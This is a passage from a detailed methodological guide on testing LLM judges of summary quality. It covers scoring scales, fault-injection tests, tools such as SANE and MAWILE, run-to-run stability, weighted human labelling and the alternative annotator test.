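A company can still use a model to tidy a checklist if it restricts the changes. When Opus could only delete or merge checks, results on the security reports stayed almost the same, but on SummEdits the share of good summaries passed fell from 78.4% to 70.6%. Asgari and colleagues also protected every check that came from a person or from human labels, and blocked new checks that failed any good labelled output. Combined with a ban on deleting any check that caught something the others missed, these rules kept nine of ten revised security checklists within 5 points of their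 starting quality, but recovered only about half of the loss on SummEdits.

### Yes/no answers or graded scores

A score from 1 to 5 can distinguish a slightly awkward summary from an unreadable one, but a pass rate still requires a threshold, and the same threshold can be stricter with one judge than with another. When Asgari and colleagues asked for general scores from 1 to 5 and passed only reports with top marks, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Changing the threshold mattered just as much. At a threshold of 3, Sonnet passed 95.8% of the reports that missed a problem, compared with 58.3% at 4 and none at 5.

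A long scale can also suggest more precision than the judge has. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test on questions about meetings in which GPT-4 gave scores from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores formed only three distinct groups (1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10), so a 7 and a 9 indicated much the same quality.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models and twelve people scored the same 150 items on three scales. The models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10. On SummEval, the same model could give inconsistent scores when only the scale changed, so scores from different scales are hard to compare even after conversion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that moving from three points to five made judges slightly more reliable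 on conversations, but moving to seven brought no consistent gain.

The case for yes/no answers is good but easy to overstate. In *ResearchRubrics*, judges could mark each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Their agreement with experts, measured by F1 averaged over the possible answers, was between 0.53 and 0.57. Counting "partly" as "not" raised it to between 0.72 and 0.76. Some of this gain is automatic, because random guessing would score about 0.33 with three equally common answers and 0.5 with two. Merging the two answers lost little here, since the three systems being compared ranked in the same order either way.

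In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, adding a third answer reduced agreement much less. Pairs of judgments agreed 94.1% of the time with two answers and 92.3% with three. The third answer was "contradicted", which is easier to define than "partly satisfied". This suggests that the company could safely record whether a failed statement is a contradiction or an invention, but should avoid "partly faithful" as an answer.

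### Using the probabilities behind a score

A judge's written score hides how close it came to giving another one. Before it writes a digit, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used these probabilities to calculate an average:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose a judge gives one summary a 10% chance of scoring 2, a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 30% chance of scoring 4. For another summary, the chances of those scores are 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely score is 3 for both, but their average scores are 3.2 and 2.8.

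The method addresses two problems Liu and colleagues had noticed. Judges often gave nearly every text the same score, and whole-number scores produced many ties. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they asked it for each score 20 times and estimated the probabilities from how often each number came up. On SummEval, averaging the scores raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, and from 0.346 to 0.401 for the weaker GPT-3.5.

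Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models choose the better of two responses, and compared using the average of the judgment distribution with using the most likely judgment. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. With scores from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one dataset, and averaging raised its accuracy there from 84.0% to 88.0%. Asking for reasoning first concentrated the probabilities, so the average had less information to use.

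The same approach works for yes/no checks if the judge's provider reveals the probabilities. For example, the company could fail a summary only when the probability of "no" is above 80%, and send less certain cases to a person. It would have to choose the cutoff using labelled summaries, because a probability of 80% doesn't guarantee that the judge is right 80% of the time.

### What judges encode beyond their scores

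The classifiers that Haldar and colleagues trained on judges' internal activations covered all four SummEval criteria, not just fluency, and needed only a few dozen features from each judge. The judges' own scores came from the method in *G-EVAL*, with the average rounded to a whole number. The classifiers agreed with the experts better than those scores did in seven of the eight pairings of judge and criterion.

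The exception was Gemma on consistency, SummEval's name for faithfulness. Gemma's own scores had an alpha of 0.64, and the classifier's had 0.56. For Qwen, the classifier raised agreement on consistency from 0.53 to 0.69, so internal signals can help with faithfulness for some judges but not all.

Much of both judges' trouble with fluency came from using the scale differently from the experts. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5. Gemma matched the experts' score only 13% of the time and Qwen 25%, and when they differed, their scores were usually too low. Both still tended to rank the more fluent summaries higher. A classifier trained on expert ratings, using only the probabilities of the five scores, raised alpha from below zero to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. Using the internal activations raised it further, to 0.56 and 0.60.

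*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a larger gap with yes/no criteria. A very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had an average F1 of 0.39 when it wrote its answers, 0.42 when the researchers used its probabilities and 0.74 when a classifier read its internal state. GPT-4o supplied the reference answers, so these scores measure agreement with a larger judge's verdicts, which may be wrong.

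Haldar and colleagues tested only two open models of about 27 billion parameters, on summaries by older systems, and did not show that the judges use these features to choose a score. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which sellers of closed models don't normally provide. With a closed model as the judge, the company can still use its labelled summaries to choose a better threshold. If good summaries usually get a 3 for fluency and bad ones a 1 or 2, it should pass summaries at 3, even if the prompt describes a 3 as mediocre.

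## Testing the judge on summaries with known faults

The company now has a judge, a checklist and a rule that turns the answers into a verdict. It can test all three together with known-bad summaries, made by damaging good ones on purpose. The test has five steps:

1. Choose summaries that people have accepted as good and that the judge passes.
2. Make copies with one fault each. The judge should fail these.
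3. Make other copies with one harmless change each, such as a reworded sentence. The judge should pass these.
4. Confirm that every edit did what it was supposed to do.
5. Run the judge several times on the unedited summaries, then on both sets of copies, and compare the verdicts.

The starting summaries have to pass because a summary that already fails can't show whether the judge detected a new fault. The test also needs copies with harmless edits, because a judge that failed every edited summary would catch every fault even if it couldn't tell faults from harmless changes.

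The company should also record which check each copy fails. If the copy with the wrong date fails the grammar check but passes the date check, the judge has reached the right verdict by accident.

### From crude faults to subtle ones

Suppose Priya says only that the scanners "should" arrive on 14 May, and the starting summary is "The depot will open on 20 May. Tom will tell the staff. The scanners should arrive on 14 May. Spending has to stay under £40,000." These edits make it bad, starting with the crudest:

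| Edit | What the summary now contains |
|---|---|
| Summary of another source | "The board chose a new auditor and moved the annual dinner to November." |
| Scrambled words | "May the open 20 depot on will." |
| Wrong language | "Das Depot öffnet am 20. Mai." |
| Swapped name | "Priya will tell the staff." |
| Changed number | "Spending has to stay under £45,000." |
| Plausible invented sentence | "The team will review progress in June." |
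| Dropped hedge | "The scanners will arrive on 14 May." |
| Missing main point | Nothing about spending |

An empty summary is another useful crude test. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that translates database code and found that an empty translation beat it on every headline measure they had published. One measure compared what the original and translated code printed, and counted two blank outputs as a perfect match. The original code printed nothing in 11 of the first 20 cases, so the empty translation scored well. An empty summary would likewise pass a checklist that covers only faithfulness.

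If a judge fails a crude test, its other verdicts can't be trusted until someone finds the cause. For example, a judge that approves the minutes of a different meeting is either not comparing the summary with the transcript or not receiving the transcript, perhaps because of a bug in the program.

Passing a crude test proves little. A judge can recognise the wrong meeting from its topic without checking a single date. A short run of successes is also weak evidence about the fault it does test. If a judge catches all of n planted faults, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

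highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 faults this is about 14%. More tests would lower it, but only for faults of the same type.

The company should therefore report the judge's results for each type of fault separately. If a test set contained 90 crude faults and 10 dropped hedges, a judge that caught all the crude faults and none of the dropped hedges would score 90% overall.

### Edits that should not change the verdict

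Harmless edits also need care, because each can easily alter the meaning:

| Edit | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The depot opens on 20 May, and Tom will let the staff know." | The new wording is more certain than the source |
| Reordering | The spending limit comes first | "It" or "then" now refers to something else |
| Formatting | The sentences become bullet points | The checklist asks for a paragraph |
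| Length | "The date on which the depot will open is 20 May." | A longer version adds a claim, or a shorter one drops a main point |

Length is the hardest to change without also changing the meaning. Chen and colleagues had a model lengthen scientific sentences while keeping their meaning the same, but the model added phrases such as "as is well known", which are themselves claims. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 edits, most annotators thought that one version claimed more than the other. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected phrases on a fixed list reduced the figure to 10.9%.

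Even then, the annotators disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes a claim. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude any type of edit on which annotators agreed less than 75% of the time, so they dropped both length edits. Their stability figure therefore doesn't cover changes in length.

They have some indirect evidence on length bias. Across their seven judges, the correlation between a sentence's length and its grade ranged from 0.025 to 0.114, a slight preference for longer sentences. They also cite Norman and colleagues, who found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. Length bias seems small in recent judges, but the company should still test for it, since even a modest bias would raise the grades of a model that writes long summaries.

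### What seven judges noticed

In the most careful study of both kinds of edit, Chen and colleagues (August 2026) found that judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after harmless edits but changed only 31.9% after meaningful ones. The study tested exaggeration in single scientific statements from four domains, not in summaries.

A language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked them. Three people then read all 478 pairs without knowing which version was the original, and decided whether one version claimed more than the evidence allowed. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate a claim. The judges came from a third set of model families and gave graded scores. Chen and colleagues turned these scores into verdicts using a threshold for each judge, chosen so that the judge's verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits.

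| Edit | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| **Should change the verdict** | |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 21.0% |
| **Should not change the verdict** | |
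| Reorder clauses | 8.4% |
| Make the style more formal | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | 2.9% |

Dropped hedges were the hardest to notice, so the company should include plenty of them in its own test.

The overall figure of 31.9% is a poor predictor of how often a judge will notice other faults. A wrong date is probably easier to spot than an exaggeration, because it contradicts a specific line of the transcript. The judges were also mostly small, cheap models, and a larger one may do better. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, noticed 56.1% of the meaningful edits, while Llama 4 Scout noticed 9.3%.

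The paper's abstract reports how exaggeration changes when a model is told to be accurate, but a later section lists that effect as not measured. The figures in the table don't depend on that experiment.

Chen and colleagues describe an artificial judge to prove that stability and response don't limit each other. The judge keeps its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and changes it with probability r after a meaningful one. No edit is both harmless and meaningful, so the two rules never apply to the same case, and s and r can each take any value from 0 to 1. A judge that never changes its verdict (s = 1, r = 0) and one that changes it after every edit (s = 0, r = 1) both average 0.5, and J would be 0 for both, so a single number can't show which problem a judge has.

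The proof shows only that every combination is possible. Real judges could still follow a pattern, since the artificial judge must be told in advance which edits are harmless. The measurements suggest that any such pattern is loose. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Nemotron 3 Nano both left their verdicts unchanged on 90.6% of the harmless edits, but DeepSeek detected 24.5% of the meaningful ones and Nemotron 44.7%.

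### Whether the study was the first

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether judges respond to meaningful edits. In its "label flip" test, a model rewrites a response so that the correct verdict is reversed, and a reliable judge should reverse its verdict too. The software also tests paraphrases, formatting and length. Chen and colleagues, who published five months later, mistakenly write that earlier work had tested whether judges ignore harmless edits but, to their knowledge, never whether they respond to meaningful ones.

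An even older example is FBI, a test set from 2024. According to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), it contains 2,400 altered responses in 22 categories, and people checked every alteration.

Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues make a narrower claim. They acknowledge an earlier test with meaningful edits and say their contribution is to measure both properties together on text, with people deciding which edits should change the verdict. This claim is more plausible because the Harness offers human review but doesn't require it.

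### The Judge Reliability Harness

The Harness uses one model to edit responses that already have labels and another to check the edits. In the published experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote most of the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. A person could then accept, correct or reject each edit.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table gives their average scores on two sets of responses to harmful requests, FORTRESS and HarmBench:

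| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed label | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Formatting (three versions) | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% |
| Longer response | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Same response repeated | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On FORTRESS, the judges gave the right verdict on only half of the responses with reversed labels. But each test started from about ten responses, so one response could move a judge's score by about ten points.

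The scores also mix the effect of formatting with errors the judge was already making. The Harness counts a verdict as correct if it matches the expected label, so a judge that was wrong about the original response will usually be marked wrong on the formatting test too, even if the formatting had no effect on it. These scores don't establish Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting does more damage than rewording, and on FORTRESS the order is reversed. Comparing each verdict with the judge's verdict on the unedited text would separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues did this and found that formatting changed 2.9% of verdicts.

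A harder test used 16 long transcripts of AI agents at work. A model edited the transcripts so that the agent broke a rule, and each judge had to notice the violation. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed five of the 16 violations, and the other three judges missed two each. Planting a believable fault in a long text can be difficult for a model too. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited transcripts before the test, partly because safety restrictions kept the editing model from writing convincing violations.

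### MAWILE

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool with a catalogue of 16 edits that should leave the judge's verdict unchanged and seven that should worsen it. The second group includes adding an unsupported claim, introducing a factual inconsistency and removing something the task required. A planning model suggests which edits suit the judge, and the user can change the list. A validation model, separate from the judge, rejects edits that don't do what they should.

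MAWILE also changes the judge's instructions, for example by reordering the criteria. In one demonstration, this changed 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts, compared with 4.0% when the instructions stayed the same. The company should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use.

The clearest results come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which judges decided whether an answer and its reasoning were correct. The ranges show results with two different models writing the edits:

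| Judge | Accuracy on unedited answers | Verdicts changed by harmless edits | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% to 98.4% | 0.3% to 0.6% | 48.6% to 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% to 96.8% | 0.7% | 41.1% to 54.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.4% to 90.8% | 3.6% to 3.9% | 9.2% to 10.0% |

Gemma caught only about one in ten planted faults, although it judged nine in ten unedited answers correctly. All three judges look good on the first two columns alone.

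Some of the missed faults may not have counted as faults by this judge's criteria. Breaking a required format makes a response worse in general but doesn't make a mathematical answer wrong. In MAWILE's demonstration on conversations, the judge missed every format violation. A planted fault is a fair test only if it violates an item on the judge's checklist.

The same applies to harmless edits. MAWILE's catalogue lists a change in expressed confidence as harmless, but for the company, changing "should arrive" to "will arrive" is a fault. Chen and colleagues planned to use added hedges as a harmless edit, then removed them because a hedge changes the strength of a claim.

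### SANE

In Ludwick and Hsiao's tool, an AI agent designs the tests for each judge instead of choosing them from a fixed catalogue. The agent reads the judge's instructions and some examples, works out what the judge should be able to notice, and writes recipes for edits, each with a prediction of how the judge's score should change. For instance, adding an insult to a text should not lower its toxicity score.

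Three votes by GPT-5.2 then decide whether each test is valid. Suppose the recipe is "change a date in the summary":

- The recipe has to suit the judge. A wrong date is a fair test for a faithfulness judge but not for a grammar judge.
- The edited text has to follow the recipe. Changing "20 May" to "the 20th of May" doesn't change the date.
- The predicted result has to apply to that summary. If the original date was wrong, the edit may have corrected it.

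Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Harness on the same 1,200 summarisation examples, drawn from news, media interviews and council meetings. They used each tool to test judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the edits for both tools.

| | SANE | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes applied to a judge | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that suited the judge | 108 | 25 |
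| Recipes with mostly valid tests | 77 | 21 |
| Recipes that revealed a fault in the judge | 31 | 10 |

SANE found more faults mainly because it wrote more recipes. The proportion of valid tests was similar, at 56.8% for SANE and 60.6% for the Harness. About four in ten automatically written tests were unusable, which is why step 4 of the procedure matters. Even when a SANE recipe suited the judge, about 30% of the resulting tests were invalid. If nobody had removed them, a perfect judge might have appeared to miss up to 30% of the faults.

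### Tests with identical items

A judge that compares two summaries should call it a tie when they are identical. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference between exact duplicates "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

They tested two judges with two prompts each. Both judges declared a tie on all 102 pairs of duplicates with either prompt. But when the answers differed and one was better, the stricter prompt often led the judges to miss the better one. One judge, Qwen2.5-32B, picked the better answer 82.4% of the time with the neutral prompt but 58.8% with the strict one, mostly because it declared many more ties. A judge that always declared a tie would pass the test with duplicates, so this test also needs to be paired with one in which the right answer is not a tie.

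Usami and colleagues also found that empty inputs need their own category. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but chose a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or blank texts. The combined error rate of 67% doesn't describe its performance on either group.

The company's judge grades one summary at a time, so it can't choose between two identical summaries. The closest equivalent test is to submit the same summary twice and compare the verdicts.

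### When the same summary gets a different verdict

A judge can give different verdicts on identical inputs, even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word. Grynets and colleagues report that one of their judges changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at this setting. That judge was assessing translated database code, so the figure may not apply to summaries.

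Other judges are much steadier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on comparisons between answers. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdicts varied at all. Ayyagari suspects the flips come from small rounding differences that arise when a server processes many requests together, but did not test this.

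A judge's consistency depends partly on its temperature setting. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

Verdicts that change between runs tend to be on borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a judge called Jev five times on a set of student answers, and 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once. Every change was on an item for which Jev's average probability of "yes" was between 40% and 60%.

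Random changes largely cancel out in a total, because some summaries move from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini put the same models in its top group in all ten runs, whatever the size of the group. The noisier Sonnet judges, however, changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Verdicts that change between identical runs matter more in a test with edits, because the changes look like responses to the edits. Suppose the judge changes 5% of its verdicts when rerun on the same input and 8% after a paraphrase. The paraphrase then accounts for only about three percentage points of the 8%. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested 25 judges with reworded instructions, recommends always reporting stability next to a baseline from identical runs.

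A good repeat score can't replace the other tests. In the MAWILE experiments, Gemma 3 4B changed at most 0.4% of its verdicts when it compared the same pair of search answers again, but at least 13.8% after harmless edits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, says that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces random changes but doesn't correct a consistent mistake.

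The company should also confirm that it can read the judge's verdicts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) checks for missing, out-of-range, duplicated and constant scores before any other analysis. In one test by Usami and colleagues, a model wrapped 211 of its 612 answers in formatting marks that broke the required format. A program that treated unreadable answers as "no" would have credited that judge with catching faults it had missed.

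### Edits by the judge's own model

If the same model writes the faults, checks them and judges them, it may miss the same things at each stage. A model that is poor at detecting dropped hedges is unlikely to plant them well, and as the checker it may discard good examples because it detects no difference. The results can look excellent because the model's judgments are being compared with its own, as with the checklist that a model tested on its own reports.

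Chen and colleagues avoided this by using separate model families and human annotators. The Harness experiments were less strict, since GPT-4o mini wrote edits for a test that included GPT-4o as a judge, and Gemini 3 Pro checked edits for a test that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ludwick and Hsiao used Opus 5 to write their edits and left it out of their comparison of judges.

The model that writes the edits affects the results even when it is unrelated to the judge. When Hassell and colleagues switched the writer between Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, the share of planted faults that judges caught shifted by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The share of verdicts that changed after harmless edits shifted by only 0.5 points. The company should therefore use the same set of edits for every judge it compares, and preferably have two models write them.

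### Faults that are too easy

Planted faults can be easier to spot than the ones models make naturally. A model asked to insert an error may write something obviously out of place, whereas the evaluated model's own errors usually fit the rest of the summary.

Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by how many planted faithfulness tests they passed, and again by how well they separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in *FaithBench*, where people had labelled natural errors. With SANE's tests, the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.852, where 1 means the same order. With the Harness's tests, it was 0.100, or almost no relationship. Judges that differed greatly on the human labels had similarly high pass rates on the Harness's tests.

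The comparison somewhat favours SANE, because it used 165 SANE tests and only 55 from the Harness, and the people who ran it had built SANE. It also covers only faithfulness. But the same model wrote both sets of edits, so the difference probably comes from the design of the tests. A company that chose its judge using the Harness's scores could easily have picked a poor one.

The company can make the faults it inserts more realistic by copying mistakes from the 100 bad summaries that people have already labelled. If the small model often assigns one event's date to another, the test should include many edits of that kind. The company also has to compare the judge's performance on inserted faults with its performance on natural errors.

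### Answers the judge can guess

A judge may also identify the edited summaries without checking them against the source. Suppose the company adds an invented sentence to copies of 50 summaries and leaves the originals unchanged. Every bad summary is longer than its original, so a judge that gives longer summaries lower scores could do well on the test.

Chen and colleagues looked for clues of this kind in public test sets. They trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters, and gave them no evidence to check. Given two answers, the classifiers picked the one labelled as better 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper reports this range for five sets, but one has no pairs, so the figures come from four.

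Controlling for length in only one direction can make length a new clue to the better answer. RewardBench, one of the four sets, required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. Length was least predictive in RM-Bench, at 54.7%, because it includes every pair in three different styles.

Known-bad summaries are especially vulnerable because their labels come directly from how someone made them. Chen and colleagues ran the same classifiers on their own dataset, also labeled by how each text was produced, and the classifiers were right on 99.6% of the pairs.

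The remedy is to match each harmful edit with a harmless one of the same shape:

| Harmful edit | Matching harmless edit |
|---|---|
| Add "The team will review progress in June." | Add "Tom proposed the opening date." |
| Delete the spending limit | Delete a minor detail |
| Change £40,000 to £45,000 | Change £40,000 to 40,000 pounds |

The same model should write both columns, so that differences in style don't reveal which copies are bad. The company can then try a few simple rules, such as "fail the longer copy", on the matched pairs. If any rule is right much more than half the time, the test set needs more work before the company can use it to evaluate the judge.

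## Checking the judge against human labels

A judge that catches planted errors may still miss the mistakes that the evaluated model makes by itself. To weed out careless annotators, the hotel study, *Real-World Summarization*, included examples with a planted error that was meant to be obvious. Two judge models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, caught it, while only 24% of the human annotators passed the checks. On the real highlights, however, o3-mini marked very few errors, and Gemma 3 marked too few of the statements that the hotel's description didn't support.

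A planted fault usually changes one detail of a good summary, but the small model's own mistakes often come from misreading several lines together, for example when Tom offers to tell the staff, Priya says she might do it, and they settle on Tom ten minutes later. The test also leaves out any kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant. The company therefore needs people to label real summaries too.

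### Choosing which summaries to label

A random sample is the simplest choice, but it wastes effort when most summaries are good. If 20% are bad, people have to read about 500 to find 100 bad ones. The company can find bad summaries faster by labelling a larger share of the suspicious ones, such as those the judge fails or those that contain a number that isn't in the transcript. It also has to label some that look fine, because those include the bad summaries the judge missed.

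Each labelled summary then needs a weight, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the small model has written another 1,000 summaries, and the company labels half of those the judge failed and a sixth of those it passed:

| | Summaries | Labelled | Weight | Labelled bad | Labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge failed | 220 | 110 | 2 | 70 | 40 |
| Judge passed | 780 | 130 | 6 | 10 | 120 |

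Without the weights, the judge seems to catch 70 of 80 bad summaries (88%) and pass 120 of 160 good ones (75%). The weights correct both figures:

bad caught = (70 × 2) / (70 × 2 + 10 × 6) = 140 / 200 = 70%

good passed = (120 × 6) / (120 × 6 + 40 × 2) = 720 / 800 = 90%

These are the same rates as in the running example. The company collected those 200 labels before the judge had graded anything, so it could calculate the rates without weights.

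The ten bad summaries that the judge passed have a large effect on the result. If people had found seven instead of ten, the share of bad summaries caught would be 77%. The company should therefore spend a good part of its labelling budget on summaries the judge passed. Within each group, a program should pick the summaries at random. If a person picks the interesting ones, their chances of selection are unknown, so weighting can't correct for how they were chosen.

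### Labelling them

The labelling has five steps:

1. Write guidelines that contain the judge's own questions, with examples and a rule for harmless additions.
2. Have the annotators practise on a small batch, compare their answers and clear up any vague wording.
3. Have at least two people label each summary separately, without seeing the judge's verdict.
4. Save these first answers, then settle the disagreements.
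5. Divide the labelled summaries into a set for tuning the judge and a set for testing it.

Human annotators and the judge have to answer the same questions, or they may disagree only because their rules differ. If the annotators accept "Leeds is in the north of England" but the judge's prompt forbids it, the judge will seem to make mistakes when it is following its instructions.

An annotator who sees the verdict "fail, wrong date" will look at the date first, and may accept the complaint without much thought or overlook a second fault. The labels would then partly reflect the judge's verdicts. For the same reason, the summaries should be in random order, so that annotators can't tell from the order which ones the judge failed.

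Researchers often don't report how they did their human evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 things a paper should report about it, including the guidelines, the number of annotators and how disagreements were resolved. Of the 284 recent papers it reviewed on long generated texts, only about half gave the guidelines.

The annotators' training shows how much work careful labelling takes. Over three weeks, they labelled ten papers, discussed their answers with the lead researchers, and labelled five more. On the last five, they still matched the leads' agreed answers on only 81% of the yes/no questions, most of which were as simple as whether a paper says how many annotators it used.

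Labels from paid online annotators can be unreliable. The hotel study recruited 124 people online, ran three pilots, offered a bonus for passing the attention checks and spent almost £800. Experts from the company then reviewed 60 passages the annotators had marked as errors and found no error in 32 of them. The problem was worse with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a piece of information marked it as wrong, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

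A meeting transcript is much longer than a hotel description, so the company should expect more of these false alarms. It could have its own staff label the summaries and quote the passage that contradicts the summary. When an annotator reports that a claim is invented, there is no passage to quote, so a second person should search the transcript before the company accepts the label.

Annotators who disagree can go back to the transcript together, and a third person can decide if they still differ. If the company excludes ambiguous summaries, it should report how many, because the judge will look better without them.

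The company has to keep the test set hidden from whoever is improving the prompt, because a revised checklist tends to do better on the examples used to revise it, as Asgari and colleagues found. Summaries of the same meeting all belong in the same set. Once someone changes the prompt in response to a test result, the summaries in that test become tuning data, and the next test needs new ones.

### What disagreement between people hides

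Suppose two annotators each label 90% of the summaries correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If each annotator labels 90% of the summaries correctly, a perfect judge would agree with each of them on only 90%. A judge that agrees with one annotator 90% of the time may therefore have made no mistakes. A worse judge could even score higher by making the same mistakes as the annotators, for example if they all overlook the change from "should arrive" to "will arrive". Labels settled through discussion raise the agreement a perfect judge can reach, because discussion removes some of the annotators' mistakes, but it can't remove the ones that everyone makes.

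How researchers combine the human labels can also change the measured agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. The first standard is very lenient because when experts are split between "pass" and "fail", either answer counts as agreement.

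### Whether the judge can stand in for an annotator

Since people also disagree with each other, a fairer standard is whether the judge fits in with a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced, checks this. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

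1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana.
2. For each summary, count how many of the other annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with Ana.
3. Work out the share of summaries on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε.
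5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 summaries the judge does better than Ana on 8, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 80. The judge's share is 88% and Ana's is 92%, so she leads by 0.04. The test statistic is:

t = (0.04 − ε) / (s / √100)

Here s, the standard deviation of the differences, is about 0.45. The judge wins with ε = 0.2 (t = −3.6, p ≈ 0.0003) but not with ε = 0.1 (t = −1.3, p ≈ 0.09).

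The test includes this allowance because a judge costs much less than a person, so a slightly worse judge may still be worth having. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test is therefore easiest to pass when experts do the labelling, which is often when mistakes do the most harm. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, and a company that can't tolerate missed errors has good reason to choose a smaller one.

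If only one expert is available, the company can recruit less qualified annotators and test whether their labels or the judge's agree more closely with the expert's.

The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's and measures how much the agreement changes, using Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if this condition holds in at least 95% of them:

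alpha with the judge + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it) > alpha without it

If the human labelers have an alpha of 0.60, for example, the judge may lower it by less than 0.04. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs with the standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. On one set of images with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

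The allowance grows as human agreement falls, so a judge that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Neither version can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators, and a pass doesn't show how many bad summaries the judge accepts.

### What SummEval shows about judges

Much of the evidence on summary judges comes from SummEval (2021), in which 16 systems summarised the same 100 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (faithfulness to the article), fluency and relevance.

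A bad judge can pass the alternative annotator test when experts give most summaries the same rating. In SummEval, the experts' majority rating for consistency was 5 on 89% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered "5" would tie with them on at least that many and would pass. Mistral 7B, a small model, came close to doing this. It passed on consistency with a much higher score than better models, although its ratings across all four qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'.

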